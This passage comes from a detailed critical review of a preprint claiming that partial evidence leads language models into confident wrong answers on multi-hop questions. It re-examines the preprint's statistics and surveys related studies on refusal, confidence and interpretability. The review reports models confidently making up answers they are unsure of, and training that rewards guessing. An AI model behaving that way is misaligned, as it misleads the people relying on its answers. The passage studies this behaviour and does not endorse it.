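The four-hop questions give better support. With three facts, the model had every bridge fact but not the final answer, and PHC dropped to 0.486. If the correlation is 0.5, that is about 2.8 standard errors below the starting value. But there were only 76 questions, and PHC doesn't show whether confident errors fell.

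### A curve fitted to one peak

Lathkar goes further and proposes a curve for the size of the rise. If *r* is the share of the chain needed to trigger it, k*(n)/n, then the rise is proportional to:

f(r) = r^α × (1 − r)^β

The curve peaks at r = α/(α + β). The three-hop peak is at one fact out of three, so Lathkar sets the peak at r = 1/3 and estimates that α is about 1 and β about 2.

But a peak at 1/3 only shows that β is twice α. This is true of α = 1 and β = 2, and also of α = 10 and β = 20, which give a very different curve. The rise at four hops (r = 1/4) should be 95% as large as the rise at three hops with the first pair, and 59% as large with the second. To choose between them, you would need the size of the rise at another value of *r*.

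The four-hop result could have provided this, but PHC fell there, and the curve can't produce a fall. The location of the peak is also uncertain, because the threshold formula keeps *r* at or below 1/3, so no experiment at the predicted threshold could show whether the rise would be larger at 1/2. The curve adds two parameters but no prediction that the data support.

### What else changes with the number of hops?

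Even a reliable difference between two-hop and three-hop questions wouldn't show that the number of hops caused it, because evidence is also harder to find for longer chains. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (Mo, Mo and Zhu, 2026) measured this on MuSiQue with a system that splits each question into steps and searches for each one. A language model then judged whether the passages found so far contained the fact needed for that step.

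| Step in the chain | Needed fact was in the passages |
|---|---|
| First | 68.5% |
| Second | 43.7% |
| Third | 30.7% |
| Fourth | 18.5% |

If the steps were independent, the passages would contain every fact needed to answer about 30% of two-hop questions, 9% of three-hop questions and 2% of four-hop questions. The steps aren't independent, so these figures only roughly show how quickly complete evidence becomes rare as hops are added.

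Coverage may be even worse in Lathkar's plain system, which searches only once, using the original question. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026) distinguishes passages that no search could have found from those that the system never searched for. A single search for the Giles question can't look up which country Belfast is in, because the system hasn't yet identified Belfast as relevant.

Accuracy was also much lower when more facts were missing. Mo and colleagues trained a small model to estimate how many steps lacked their fact. The system answered 68.7% of questions correctly when the estimate was zero, 52.9% when it was one and 8.5% when it was four. To isolate the effect of chain length, an experimenter would have to compare two-hop and three-hop questions with the same number of missing facts. To count them, it wouldn't be enough to check that the system had the right paragraph, because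 in nearly half of the failed steps it did, but the judge couldn't find the fact in it.

Missing evidence doesn't necessarily become a more common cause of errors as chains get longer, though. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) sorted by cause 100 errors that a model trained to use a search tool made on MuSiQue. Irrelevant search results caused 47% of the errors at two hops, 49% at three and 50% at four. The sample is small, with only 20 four-hop errors, but it gives no sign that three-hop questions fail for a special reason.

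The hop count can also be misleading, because models can often answer a question without the evidence for every hop. In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) took questions that three recent models could answer and removed the evidence for one step at a time. The models failed only 27.4% of the time on MuSiQue, 16.6% on HotpotQA and 17.0% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. They could often remember the missing fact, find it elsewhere in the text or take a shortcut.

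This is a problem for the threshold formula, which relies on the official number of hops. In a three-hop chain, supplying one fact leaves only one missing if the model has already learned another, but two if it has learned none. The formula counts both cases as one fact out of three.

Tao and colleagues rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions with invented names and plausible false trails. Removing the evidence for one step then caused failure 94.4% of the time. The hop count would be much more meaningful with these questions, but they would test a model's willingness to guess rather than its use of memory.

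Longer chains can be harder even with all the evidence present. In *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between*, Baker, Raut and colleagues (2024) tested questions of two to four hops, with all the relevant documents placed among 20 documents. GPT-3.5 and an open model generally did better when the relevant documents were next to each other. Both models are now old, and the effect may be smaller in a prompt with only five passages.

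### Do models decline less often on longer chains?

*HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models on 889 unanswerable questions with two to five steps. Each question had one flawed step, which contained a false premise, asked for something unknown or left out a necessary detail. The models could search Wikipedia up to eight times, and the prompt did not suggest that they could decline to answer.

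Every model was less likely to decline for the right reason at five steps than at two. The drop wasn't steady, and three models did slightly better at five steps than at four. Many of the extra failures weren't wrong answers, which a single error rate would hide. Kimi-K2.6 used up its searches without answering on 15.5% of two-step questions and 63.3% of five-step ones, whereas GPT-5.4 mostly made up an answer at every length.

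The position of the flaw also mattered. The table covers the four models that declined correctly most often overall. Each cell shows how often a model declined correctly, then how often it made up an answer.

| Model | Flaw in first step | Flaw in middle step | Flaw in last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 29.6% / 66.2% | 31.2% / 61.0% | 55.4% / 37.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 19.0% / 75.9% | 20.8% / 68.8% | 39.1% / 47.3% |
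| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% / 60.2% | 11.7% / 49.8% | 36.9% / 38.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 16.7% / 81.0% | 7.8% / 90.9% | 38.5% / 59.0% |

All ten models correctly declined to answer most often when the flaw was in the last step, after a series of steps they could complete. Finding several true facts therefore doesn't always lead a model to invent the next one. But a flaw in the last step may be easier to notice, because it concerns what the question asks for.

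A flaw in the middle of the chain is closer to Lathkar's one-fact condition than a flaw in the first step, since the model can complete the first part of the chain and the question continues past the gap. GPT-5.4 made up answers more often when the flaw was in the middle, as anchoring would predict, but the other nine models did so less often. The comparison is confounded by chain length, because a chain with a flaw in the middle has at least three steps and longer chains use up more searches. An experiment on anchoring should therefore vary the position of the missing fact separately from the length of the chain.

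## Are more capable models more prone to it?

Lathkar argues that stronger models confabulate more confidently, but the evidence for this is weak. PHC was higher in the stronger Claude models in one set of answers, but almost identical in the two Claude models tested in a second set. The main supplied-facts experiment covered only three models, and the effect of giving them one fact had no clear relation to their capability. Other research shows that stronger models answer more multi-hop questions correctly, although some of the strongest still guess when they could decline.

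### PHC in five models

The preprint compares five models on MuSiQue's three-hop questions, with retrieved passages but no supplied facts. It measures capability by scores on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. The intervals below come from the standard-error formula for an AUC, on the assumption that every model had the same share of label-1 questions (99 out of 160).

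| Model | Arena score | Questions | PHC | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1042 | 32 | 0.438 | 0.23 to 0.65 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1179 | 160 | 0.582 | 0.49 to 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 1285 | 77 | 0.527 | 0.39 to 0.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1294 | 160 | 0.702 | 0.62 to 0.78 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1350 | 160 | 0.731 | 0.65 to 0.81 |

Lathkar calls this a scaling law and warns that upgrading to a stronger model without changing the routing software will let more confident errors through.

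The Llama result is weak evidence because 32 questions are compatible with anything from strongly normal behaviour to clear inversion. Lathkar trusts the comparison within the Claude family most. The three Claude models answered the same 160 questions with the same document index, prompt and labels. They also come from one company, so Lathkar assumes their training was similar and attributes the remaining differences to capability.

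GPT-4o doesn't fit the pattern. Its Arena score is only 9 points below Sonnet's and well above Haiku's, yet its PHC is lower than either model's. Lathkar suggests that OpenAI's training on human feedback made GPT-4o less likely to sound confident when wrong. That is plausible, but if training can matter this much, it could also explain differences between Claude models. Haiku 4.5 belongs to an earlier generation than the other two Claude models, so its training may well have differed.

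The Claude results also don't show a steady increase. Opus is 0.029 above Sonnet, which is well within chance. Sonnet is 0.120 above Haiku, or about 2.0 standard errors if the two values are independent and 2.8 if their correlation is 0.5. This is reasonable evidence that Haiku's PHC was lower than Sonnet's in this set of answers.

The gap disappeared in the supplied-facts experiment, which Lathkar ran on Sonnet, Haiku and Llama with the same 160 questions and Sonnet's labels. The last two columns show PHC in that experiment before Lathkar added any facts.

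| Model | Main comparison | Second set, lexical score | Second set, UncertaintyDetector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.438 | 0.616 | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.582 | 0.570 | 0.614 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.702 | 0.613 | 0.616 |

With the UncertaintyDetector, Sonnet led Haiku by 0.120 in the first set and by 0.002 in the second. Under the lexical score, Llama had the highest PHC of the three models, although it is the weakest by Arena score. The preprint gives no reason to trust the first set more than the second.

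### A stronger model can raise PHC by being right

Sharing labels between models makes the results harder to interpret, because each label records whether the graph system scored higher than one particular model's plain answer. The labels shared by the Claude models presumably come from Sonnet, which wrote the answers for both systems in the main experiment.

Suppose Sonnet answers the question about Billy Giles with "the euro" and the graph system answers "pound sterling", so the label is 1. If Opus reads the same passages and confidently answers "pound sterling", its PHC rises even though it is right.

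A stronger model should correct more of Sonnet's mistakes and sound confident when it does. PHC could therefore rise with capability because stronger models make fewer errors. The preprint doesn't report F1 for Opus, so readers can't check how many of these questions Opus got right.

Llama's 0.438 doesn't have this problem, because Lathkar calculated it with labels from Llama's own answers, but the table of five models therefore mixes two kinds of label. With Sonnet's labels and the lexical score, Llama's PHC was 0.616. Lathkar takes this as a sign that models from different families confabulate confidently on the same questions. It could also mean that Llama sounded confident on questions that it got right and Sonnet got wrong.

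### How strong is a correlation of 0.9?

Lathkar reports a rank correlation of 0.9 between Arena score and PHC across the five models, with a p-value of 0.037. The correlation depends only on the order of the models:

| | Llama | Haiku | GPT-4o | Sonnet | Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by Arena score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Rank by PHC | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

Haiku and GPT-4o each differ by one place, so the squared differences add up to 2. The formula for the rank correlation of *n* models gives:

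ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9

The p-value of 0.037 matches a standard approximation that is unreliable for a sample of only five models. If capability and PHC were unrelated, all 120 possible orderings of the models would be equally likely. One ordering matches the Arena ranking exactly, and four others swap one pair of neighbours, which gives a correlation of 0.9. So 5 of the 120 orderings reach at least 0.9. Another 5 reach −0.9 or lower, and a two-sided test counts these too because they would be equally strong evidence of a relationship. The exact p-value is therefore 10/120, or 0.083, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold.

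A one-sided test gives 5/120, or 0.042, but is only appropriate if Lathkar predicted the direction before seeing the results. Neither calculation allows for uncertainty in the PHC values. For example, replacing Llama's 0.438 with 0.616 lowers the correlation to 0.6. The two Llama values use different confidence scores as well as different labels, so 0.6 isn't a better estimate, but the drop shows how much the result depends on one model.

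The choice of capability measure matters even more. An Arena score reflects which answers people prefer in general conversation, and that may be only weakly related to how well a model chains facts from five passages. The preprint also reports average F1 with plain retrieval across the four benchmarks for every model except Opus.

| Model | Average F1 | PHC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.437 | 0.527 |
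| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.292 | 0.438 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.195 | 0.702 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.137 | 0.582 |

Of the four models, the two with the highest F1 have the lowest PHC, and the rank correlation between F1 and PHC is −0.6. The correlation between PHC and Arena score is 0.8.

This doesn't show that capable models are less prone to inversion. Of the 24 ways to order four models, 10 give a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.6, so the exact p-value is 0.42. Even a perfect correlation across four models would have a p-value of 0.083. F1 is also a poor measure of capability here, because it penalizes correct answers written as full sentences. But anyone who ranked the models by the preprint's own accuracy measure would have reached the opposite conclusion about the scaling law.

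### Which model makes more confident errors?

The confident-error rate is a closer measure of confident errors than PHC, and it ranks the models differently. On three-hop questions, 86.2% of Haiku's wrong answers had a confidence score above 0.6, compared with 48.4% of Sonnet's and 27.1% of Llama's. The preprint gives no rate for Opus or GPT-4o.

Lathkar suggests that Haiku's confident errors are spread across label-1 and label-0 questions, so they do little to raise PHC, while Sonnet's are concentrated on label-1 questions. This may be right, and it would matter to an engineer who uses confidence to choose which questions to escalate. But if the aim is to avoid confident errors, Haiku looks like the worse model. Sonnet would have to give about 1.8 times as many wrong answers as Haiku to produce the same number of confident errors, and its slightly higher average F1 on MuSiQue (0.083 against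 0.061) gives no sign that it did.

On these figures, upgrading from Haiku to Sonnet would reduce confident errors, contrary to Lathkar's warning. The usual routing rule, which escalates answers that sound unsure, would also catch less with Haiku than with Sonnet. At the preprint's threshold of 0.65, the software escalated 30% of Haiku's answers and 72% of Sonnet's across the four benchmarks.

Much of this difference may come from writing style. Lathkar notes that Haiku uses fewer hedging phrases and that engineers would have to adjust the threshold for each model. The routing decisions for the two models agreed on only 46% of questions, compared with about 41% if the software had chosen at random at the same overall rates. A score that measured question difficulty should have produced much more agreement.

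In the second set of answers, before any facts were added, the UncertaintyDetector's average was about 0.75 for Haiku and 0.79 for Sonnet, so this time Sonnet sounded more confident. The preprint therefore doesn't establish which of the two makes more confident errors.

### Supplying facts to Haiku and Llama

The results above concern inversion without supplied facts. For anchored confabulation, it matters more whether one added fact has a larger effect on stronger models. Lathkar repeated the supplied-facts experiment with Haiku and Llama, using Sonnet's labels for both. Bold marks the highest PHC in each row.

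| Model and confidence score | No facts | One fact | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, lexical | 0.613 | **0.656** | 0.595 | 0.536 |
| Haiku, lexical | 0.570 | 0.526 | **0.626** | 0.533 |
| Llama, lexical | **0.616** | 0.591 | 0.598 | 0.583 |
| Sonnet, UncertaintyDetector | **0.616** | 0.589 | 0.492 | 0.551 |
| Haiku, UncertaintyDetector | 0.614 | **0.662** | 0.565 | 0.461 |

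Lathkar concludes that weaker models need more facts before they commit to an answer. Under the lexical score, Sonnet's PHC peaks with one fact and Haiku's with two. On this view, Llama has no peak because it is too weak for one fact to trigger confident confabulation.

Under the lexical score, supplying one fact raises Sonnet's PHC and lowers Haiku's by 0.044. When the UncertaintyDetector scores the same answers, one fact lowers Sonnet's PHC and raises Haiku's by 0.048, which moves Haiku's peak to one fact. The two scores therefore disagree on whether one fact raises PHC only in the stronger model, Sonnet, or only in the weaker one.

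In Lathkar's favour, Haiku's peak comes one fact later than Sonnet's under both scores. But under the UncertaintyDetector, Sonnet's highest value is the one with no facts, so Sonnet shows no anchoring effect to compare with Haiku's. Haiku's peaks are also small, at 0.056 above its starting point under the lexical score and 0.048 under the UncertaintyDetector. Each rise is only 1.1 to 1.2 standard errors if the values being compared have a correlation of 0.5.

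Llama's PHC barely changed, with all four values within 0.033 of each other. It was still significantly above 0.5 with three facts, even though the third fact is the final answer. Lathkar infers that a weaker model needs more than three facts to override its memory, but there is no fourth fact to supply. More likely, Llama's wording is related to Sonnet's labels for some other reason. For example, questions with label 1 might lead to answers that contain more names.

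Lathkar also splits Haiku's confidence by label, though the labels record how Sonnet did. When Haiku was given one fact, its average UncertaintyDetector confidence rose from 0.756 to 0.778 on label-1 questions and fell from 0.728 to 0.722 on label-0 questions. Lathkar describes this as Haiku becoming more confident on questions it gets wrong and less confident on questions it gets right. But Haiku may have used the fact to answer some label-1 questions correctly, and may have been wrong on many label-0 questions.

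The explanation Lathkar draws from this split conflicts with the scaling law. In this account, one fact mainly causes Haiku to confabulate, because Haiku knows too little to reason through the rest of the chain. Sonnet knows more, so the same fact also helps it reason. If so, weaker models should be more prone to anchored confabulation. Marking each model's own answers as right or wrong would be a much better test of the two accounts.

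### Multi-hop questions without passages

Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, compared nine models of different sizes on 1,433 questions from six multi-hop benchmarks. The models had no passages, so they had to answer from parametric memory. The researchers asked each question in three ways:

- **Direct:** The model answers the whole question at once.
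- **Assistive:** The prompt lists all the sub-questions, and the model answers them in a single response.
- **Incremental:** The model answers one sub-question at a time. Software inserts each answer into the next sub-question, and the model doesn't see the original question.

None of these methods supplies a correct fact, so the study doesn't test anchoring. It does show how errors change with model size. On MuSiQue, direct accuracy was 9.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, 24.5% for Llama-3.3-70B and 53.9% for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 therefore made about half as many errors as the smallest Llama. Even if its errors were twice as likely to sound confident, it would produce about the same number of confident errors. (Joren and colleagues' larger models also got more questions right than the smaller Gemma when their passages were insufficient.)

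Madhwal and colleagues also tested whether models could recognise their own errors. They asked each model whether it was sure of its direct answer, and separately checked whether its direct and assistive answers agreed. They used AUC to measure how well each method separated wrong answers from right ones. A model that is more confident when wrong than when right would score below 0.5 when asked if it is sure.

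| Model | Direct accuracy on MuSiQue | "Are you sure?", MuSiQue | "Are you sure?", average of six benchmarks | Disagreement, MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 11.7% | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24.5% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.9% | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.72 |

When asked if they were sure, all three models scored above 0.5 on every benchmark (the lowest score was 0.61), so they were more likely to stand by a right answer than a wrong one. Their average scores were nearly the same, so self-doubt was about as informative in the strongest model as in the weakest.

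This is better evidence about confidence and correctness than PHC provides, because a language model marked each answer against the reference answer. It counts against the idea that stronger models are generally more confident when they are wrong. But the models gave a yes-or-no reply, which may not match how confident their original answers sounded. They also had no passages to read, and Lathkar says anchoring depends on passages.

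One result fits Lathkar's account better. On CRAG, another of the six benchmarks, Madhwal and colleagues found that frontier models could give the same wrong answer however the question was asked. Checking for disagreement therefore missed many of GPT-5.1's errors on CRAG, with an AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.74 for asking the model if it was sure. A strong model can evidently settle on a particular wrong answer, although this happened without partial evidence.

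The effect of listing the sub-questions also changed with capability. On MuSiQue, it raised Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy by 9.6 percentage points but GPT-5.1's by only 0.4. Answering one step at a time lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy by 7.8 points. Madhwal and colleagues think the strongest models already work through the steps without help, so their errors come mostly from missing knowledge. In about 67% of the failures the team analysed, both the direct and the decomposed answers were wrong.

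If they are right, supplying a correct fact should help a strong model mainly when the model doesn't already know it. An experiment on anchoring could use their sub-questions to find out which facts each model knows, and then supply one it doesn't know. Otherwise, a strong model may already know the supplied fact and learn nothing from it, while a weaker model gets new information.

### Do the newest models decline more often?

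Whether stronger models are more prone to wrong answers depends on which rate you use. Suppose a strong model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 10, while a weaker model gets 20 right and 30 wrong, and declines 50. The strong model gives fewer wrong answers overall. But of the questions it doesn't answer correctly, it gets 67% wrong instead of declining, compared with 38% for the weaker model.

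Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model from Anthropic, shows a similar contrast. According to *Behold Mythos!*, it ranked first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual recall, but only 15th on a companion measure of how often models admit ignorance or refuse instead of answering incorrectly.

More capable models don't always guess more, though. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that Claude Mythos Preview answered 70.8% of AA-Omniscience questions correctly, the highest score among the models compared. It also had the lowest rate of wrong answers, 12.1%, on a hard set of questions in 12 languages, drawn from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when the benchmark's designers collected them.

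Successive models from the same company can also move in different directions:

- **Claude Sonnet 5:** Anthropic describes its hallucination as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, the main model in the preprint. The preprint's results may therefore overstate the problem in newer Sonnet models.
- **Claude Opus 5:** Anthropic found a "surprising number of cases" in which it confidently stated an answer that it was in fact unsure about. This is close to the behaviour that Lathkar describes, but it isn't tied to partial evidence.
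- **Claude Mythos 5.1:** On factual questions without passages, Anthropic found that it declined less often than Mythos 5. It gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

The change from Mythos 5 to 5.1 suggests that a model's tendency to guess can shift without much change in its knowledge. Differences between companies can also matter more than differences in capability. In Xie and colleagues' tests of unanswerable chains, GPT-5.4 made up answers more often than the much smaller Qwen3.6-35B, regardless of where the flaw was in the chain.

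These results cover several generations of models, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced newer ones on November 9. Most of the tests ask for facts without giving the model any evidence, so they don't show how a newer model would respond when it has evidence for only some of a question's hops.

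## Why would partial evidence lead a model to commit to an answer?

Several mechanisms could explain why a model declines to answer when given no facts but answers when given one. Lathkar proposes that the supplied fact cues related facts in the model's memory, but infers this from the wording of answers rather than from measurements inside a model. Researchers studying model internals have found that a familiar name can suppress a default refusal, and that raising a model's internal confidence makes it abstain less. Either effect could produce anchored confabulation, but the experiments did not supply bridge facts.

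The mechanisms predict different effects from the first bridge fact:

| Mechanism | Effect of the first bridge fact | When the effect should be largest |
|---|---|---|
| Completion from memory | The model recalls a likely but wrong next step | The bridge entity has strong, misleading associations |
| Recognition overrides refusal | The model stops declining because it recognises a name | The supplied name is famous, even if it is irrelevant |
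| Missed or uncombined evidence | Errors fall, because the model has one less fact to find | The passages lack only that fact |
| Confidence threshold | The model answers more often, so wrong answers may rise | Its confidence was a little too low for it to answer |
| Training that rewards guessing | Little change in how often it answers | – |

Each additional bridge fact leaves the model less to invent, so all five explanations predict few errors once it has the whole chain. More than one could apply at the same time. For example, a recalled fact could raise the model's confidence, which could then keep it from refusing.

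### Completion from memory

A supplied fact can cue the next one only if the model links facts internally. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* with prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". To complete this prompt in two hops, a model has to identify Stevie Wonder, whom the prompt doesn't name, and then recall his mother.

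A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers called hidden states. Yang and colleagues converted these into word probabilities to measure how strongly Meta's LLaMA-2 models recalled Stevie Wonder. They compared prompts that described him with prompts that named a different song. At the best layer, the descriptions produced stronger recall in 71% of cases for the smallest model and 78% for the largest, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

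They then nudged the hidden states towards Stevie Wonder and checked whether the model's completion moved closer to its completion of "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did in 64% of cases for the smallest model and 61% for the largest, so the larger models' advantage in finding the bridge did not extend to using it.

When the prompt supplies the bridge fact, the model doesn't have to work out the first hop, so anchored confabulation depends on the second hop, which is weaker. In the Billy Giles example, "Belfast" would cause a confident error only if it cued Ireland and the euro more strongly than Northern Ireland and the pound. Supplying "Northern Ireland" as well should remove that error.

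Later work suggests that models don't always recall facts in the order of the question's steps, and can have a candidate answer before working out the first step. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers two older models on questions of up to four hops. The researchers copied hidden states into a separate prompt and recorded which names the model then produced. On four-hop questions, Llama 3 8B's final answer first appeared around layer 4 on average, whereas the first bridge entity appeared between layers 5 and 6.

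Liu and colleagues call this early recall an "intuition-like signal". Disrupting it lowered the probability of the correct answer, especially in the weaker model and on longer chains. A similar signal could supply a wrong answer when a chain has a gap, but they didn't show this, because they ran these tests on questions that the models answered correctly. If early recall does cause anchored confabulation, weaker models should be more prone to it, which would contradict Lathkar's scaling law.

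Newer models are much better at chaining facts from memory. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* tests models that must answer without writing out steps. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions right, compared with 9.7% and 3.9% for GPT-4. Every model tested was at or near chance on four hops. A model that can write out its steps needs this ability less, but it may not write them out when the prompt asks for a concise answer.

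In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers trained models on invented facts. The models couldn't combine two of these facts, but could sometimes combine one with a fact they already knew. A model given a bridge fact also has to connect it with older knowledge, although the bridge fact comes from the prompt instead of training. These experiments make it plausible that models complete the answer from memory, but they mostly show models reaching right answers.

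### A familiar name can override a refusal

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces what leads Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, to answer a question or decline. The paper identifies features, patterns of internal activity that roughly correspond to concepts. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user asks Haiku a question, and features for familiar people and topics suppress that group.

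When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku didn't recognise the name and declined. When they asked about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball". They then intervened on the features:

- **Activating "known answer" features on the Batkin question** made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, such as chess.
- **Inhibiting these features on the Jordan question** sometimes made it give an uncertain reply, such as "Hypothetical".

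Another of their examples is closer to anchored confabulation. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous image-recognition paper that he didn't write. When asked about a less famous researcher, it declined. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy, and inhibiting them strongly enough made Haiku decline there too. Haiku had recognised the person without knowing the requested fact.

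"Belfast" might have the same effect on the Giles question as Karpathy's name had on this one. But the question also contains "Billy Giles", which the model may not recognise, so the result depends on whether the familiar or the unfamiliar name influences the model more.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) gives some evidence on this. The researchers sorted players, films, cities and songs by whether Google's Gemma 2 models could recall facts about them. They found one direction in the models' hidden states that marks known entities and another that marks unknown ones. They steered a model by strengthening one of these directions as the model read a question.

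On 100 questions about unknown entities, strengthening the "unknown" direction made the smaller Gemma model refuse almost every time. Removing that direction greatly reduced refusals, while strengthening the "known" direction reduced them only slightly. The signal from an unfamiliar name therefore seems hard to override in Gemma, and adding a familiar name like "Belfast" might not reduce refusals much. In Haiku, activating "known answer" features also suppressed the "unknown name" features, so a familiar name could reduce refusals more.

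Recognizing an entity may also help the model complete the chain. Ferrando and colleagues found that the parts of Gemma that retrieve facts about an entity paid more attention to known entities, and that strengthening the "known" direction increased this attention. A familiar bridge entity could therefore both make the model less likely to refuse and help it retrieve related facts.

Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025), in *Where Confabulation Lives*, also found directions linked to making up facts about unknown entities, and changed models' behaviour by steering along those directions. Other things besides recognition can influence whether a model answers. Research published in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread found that asking a model to role-play as a child strengthened its "I don't know" response to a question it could normally answer.

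These interventions are good evidence that recognition affects refusal, but they don't show how much it does so in ordinary use. Lindsey and colleagues had to change features by much more than they normally vary, and activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make Haiku refuse the Jordan question. Their method gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their case studies from those prompts.

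An experimenter could separate recognition from completion by varying the supplied name. If recognition is responsible, the irrelevant fact "Paris is in France" might make a model more willing to answer the Giles question. If the model is completing the chain, only a relevant fact should have this effect, and a relevant fact about an obscure town could also work if the model knows the town's country.

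### Failing to notice or combine evidence

A model may also answer wrongly because it overlooks a fact in the prompt. In *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026) gave five small models 18 documents, two of which contained the necessary evidence. They varied the position of those two documents and the distance between them. Distance changed accuracy by less than about 3%, but position mattered more. On MuSiQue, one model's accuracy dropped by 14.7 points when both documents moved from the first third of the prompt to the last.

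When one document was in a favourable position and the other wasn't, accuracy fell to about the level for the worse position. Zhang and colleagues call this the "Weakest Link Law". This makes sense because a model needs both facts to complete the chain.

To test whether the models had overlooked the evidence, the researchers named the two documents in the prompt and said that the answer was in them. This raised accuracy on MuSiQue by 4.8 to 11.5 points when the documents were in the last third. In 20 cases where the instruction corrected a model's answer, the model's attention also shifted towards the named documents.

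Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models can combine facts but often fail to notice them. But the instruction also tells the model to disregard 16 distracting documents, so it doesn't isolate the effect of noticing the facts. Llama-3.1-8B matched the reference answer on only 40% of the MuSiQue questions even when given just the two relevant documents. Some of its other answers may have been correct but worded differently, though it probably also had trouble combining the facts.

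Other research supports this. Llama 3 8B had learned every fact needed to answer 2,508 of Liu and colleagues' multi-hop questions, but got 52% of them wrong. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes earlier analyses of models' internals, in which the models retrieved the right bridge entity but their later layers often didn't use it.

Smaller models can have trouble combining two facts even when the prompt states both. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models of up to 8 billion parameters with prompts that gave three people's birth years and stated that three others were each born in the same year as one of the first three. When asked directly for the birth year of one of the others, no model reliably did better than guessing among the three years. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.5 followed chains of two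 or three facts perfectly when the prompt contained tables of the facts and repeated the problem.

Missed evidence explains why models make mistakes, but not why giving them one more fact would cause more. A bridge fact stated next to the question is easier to notice, so it should reduce errors. It could increase them if it also directed the model to the wrong passages. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, naming two irrelevant documents lowered accuracy on MuSiQue. Naming one relevant and one irrelevant document worked better than naming two irrelevant ones, but that comparison doesn't show whether naming one of each is worse than naming none.

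Earlier work on distractors shows how passages can support a false chain of reasoning. Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024), in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, asked GPT-4 who remade a 1983 vehicular combat game by Bally Midway. They added made-up paragraphs to the prompt about a similar game by another company and the person who remade it. GPT-4 named that person, although the prompt still contained the right answer.

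With four such paragraphs, GPT-3.5's average F1 on HotpotQA fell from 78.5 to 43.1. For three of the four general-purpose models in the main comparison, paragraphs that formed a complete false chain hurt performance more than unconnected ones. This fits Lathkar's suggestion that passages make a false continuation more convincing. The tests without retrieved passages were too noisy to establish this. But Bhuiya and colleagues didn't measure confidence or supply a bridge fact. Their false chain came from the prompt, whereas Lathkar's explanation requires at least part of the chain to come from the model's memory.

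### Confidence affects whether a model answers

Whatever raises a model's confidence could also make it more willing to answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They first made GPT-4o choose an answer to each of 1,000 questions and measured the probability it assigned to its choice, adjusted to match its accuracy on other questions. Then they asked the same questions with an option to abstain.

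GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence in the first round predicted whether it would abstain much better than question difficulty did. At about 77% confidence, it was equally likely to answer or abstain.

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence causes a model to answer by steering the hidden states of Gemma 3 27B along a direction that separated its high-confidence answers from its low-confidence ones.

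| | Strongest low-confidence steering | Strongest high-confidence steering |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 66.5% | 7.0% |
| Accuracy when it answered | 59.2% | 53.7% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 14% | 43% |

The last row follows from the other two. Raising internal confidence without adding information roughly tripled the number of wrong answers. A supplied fact could have a similar but smaller effect if it raised the model's confidence more than its knowledge.

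The researchers attribute 67.1% of the steering effect to a shift in confidence from abstaining to the real answers. That figure is less informative than it sounds, because "confidence" in abstaining is the probability that the model abstains. They also found the steering direction by comparing questions where the model strongly favoured an answer over abstaining with questions where it didn't. The predictions from GPT-4o's first round avoid this problem because the model couldn't abstain then.

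A confidence threshold also offers a simpler explanation for a rise in wrong answers. The rule fitted to GPT-4o is approximately:

chance of answering = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(confidence − 0.77) / 0.20</sup>)

Suppose a model follows this rule and becomes more confident with each fact it is given. Suppose also that its confidence always matches its accuracy. The confidence levels below are invented.

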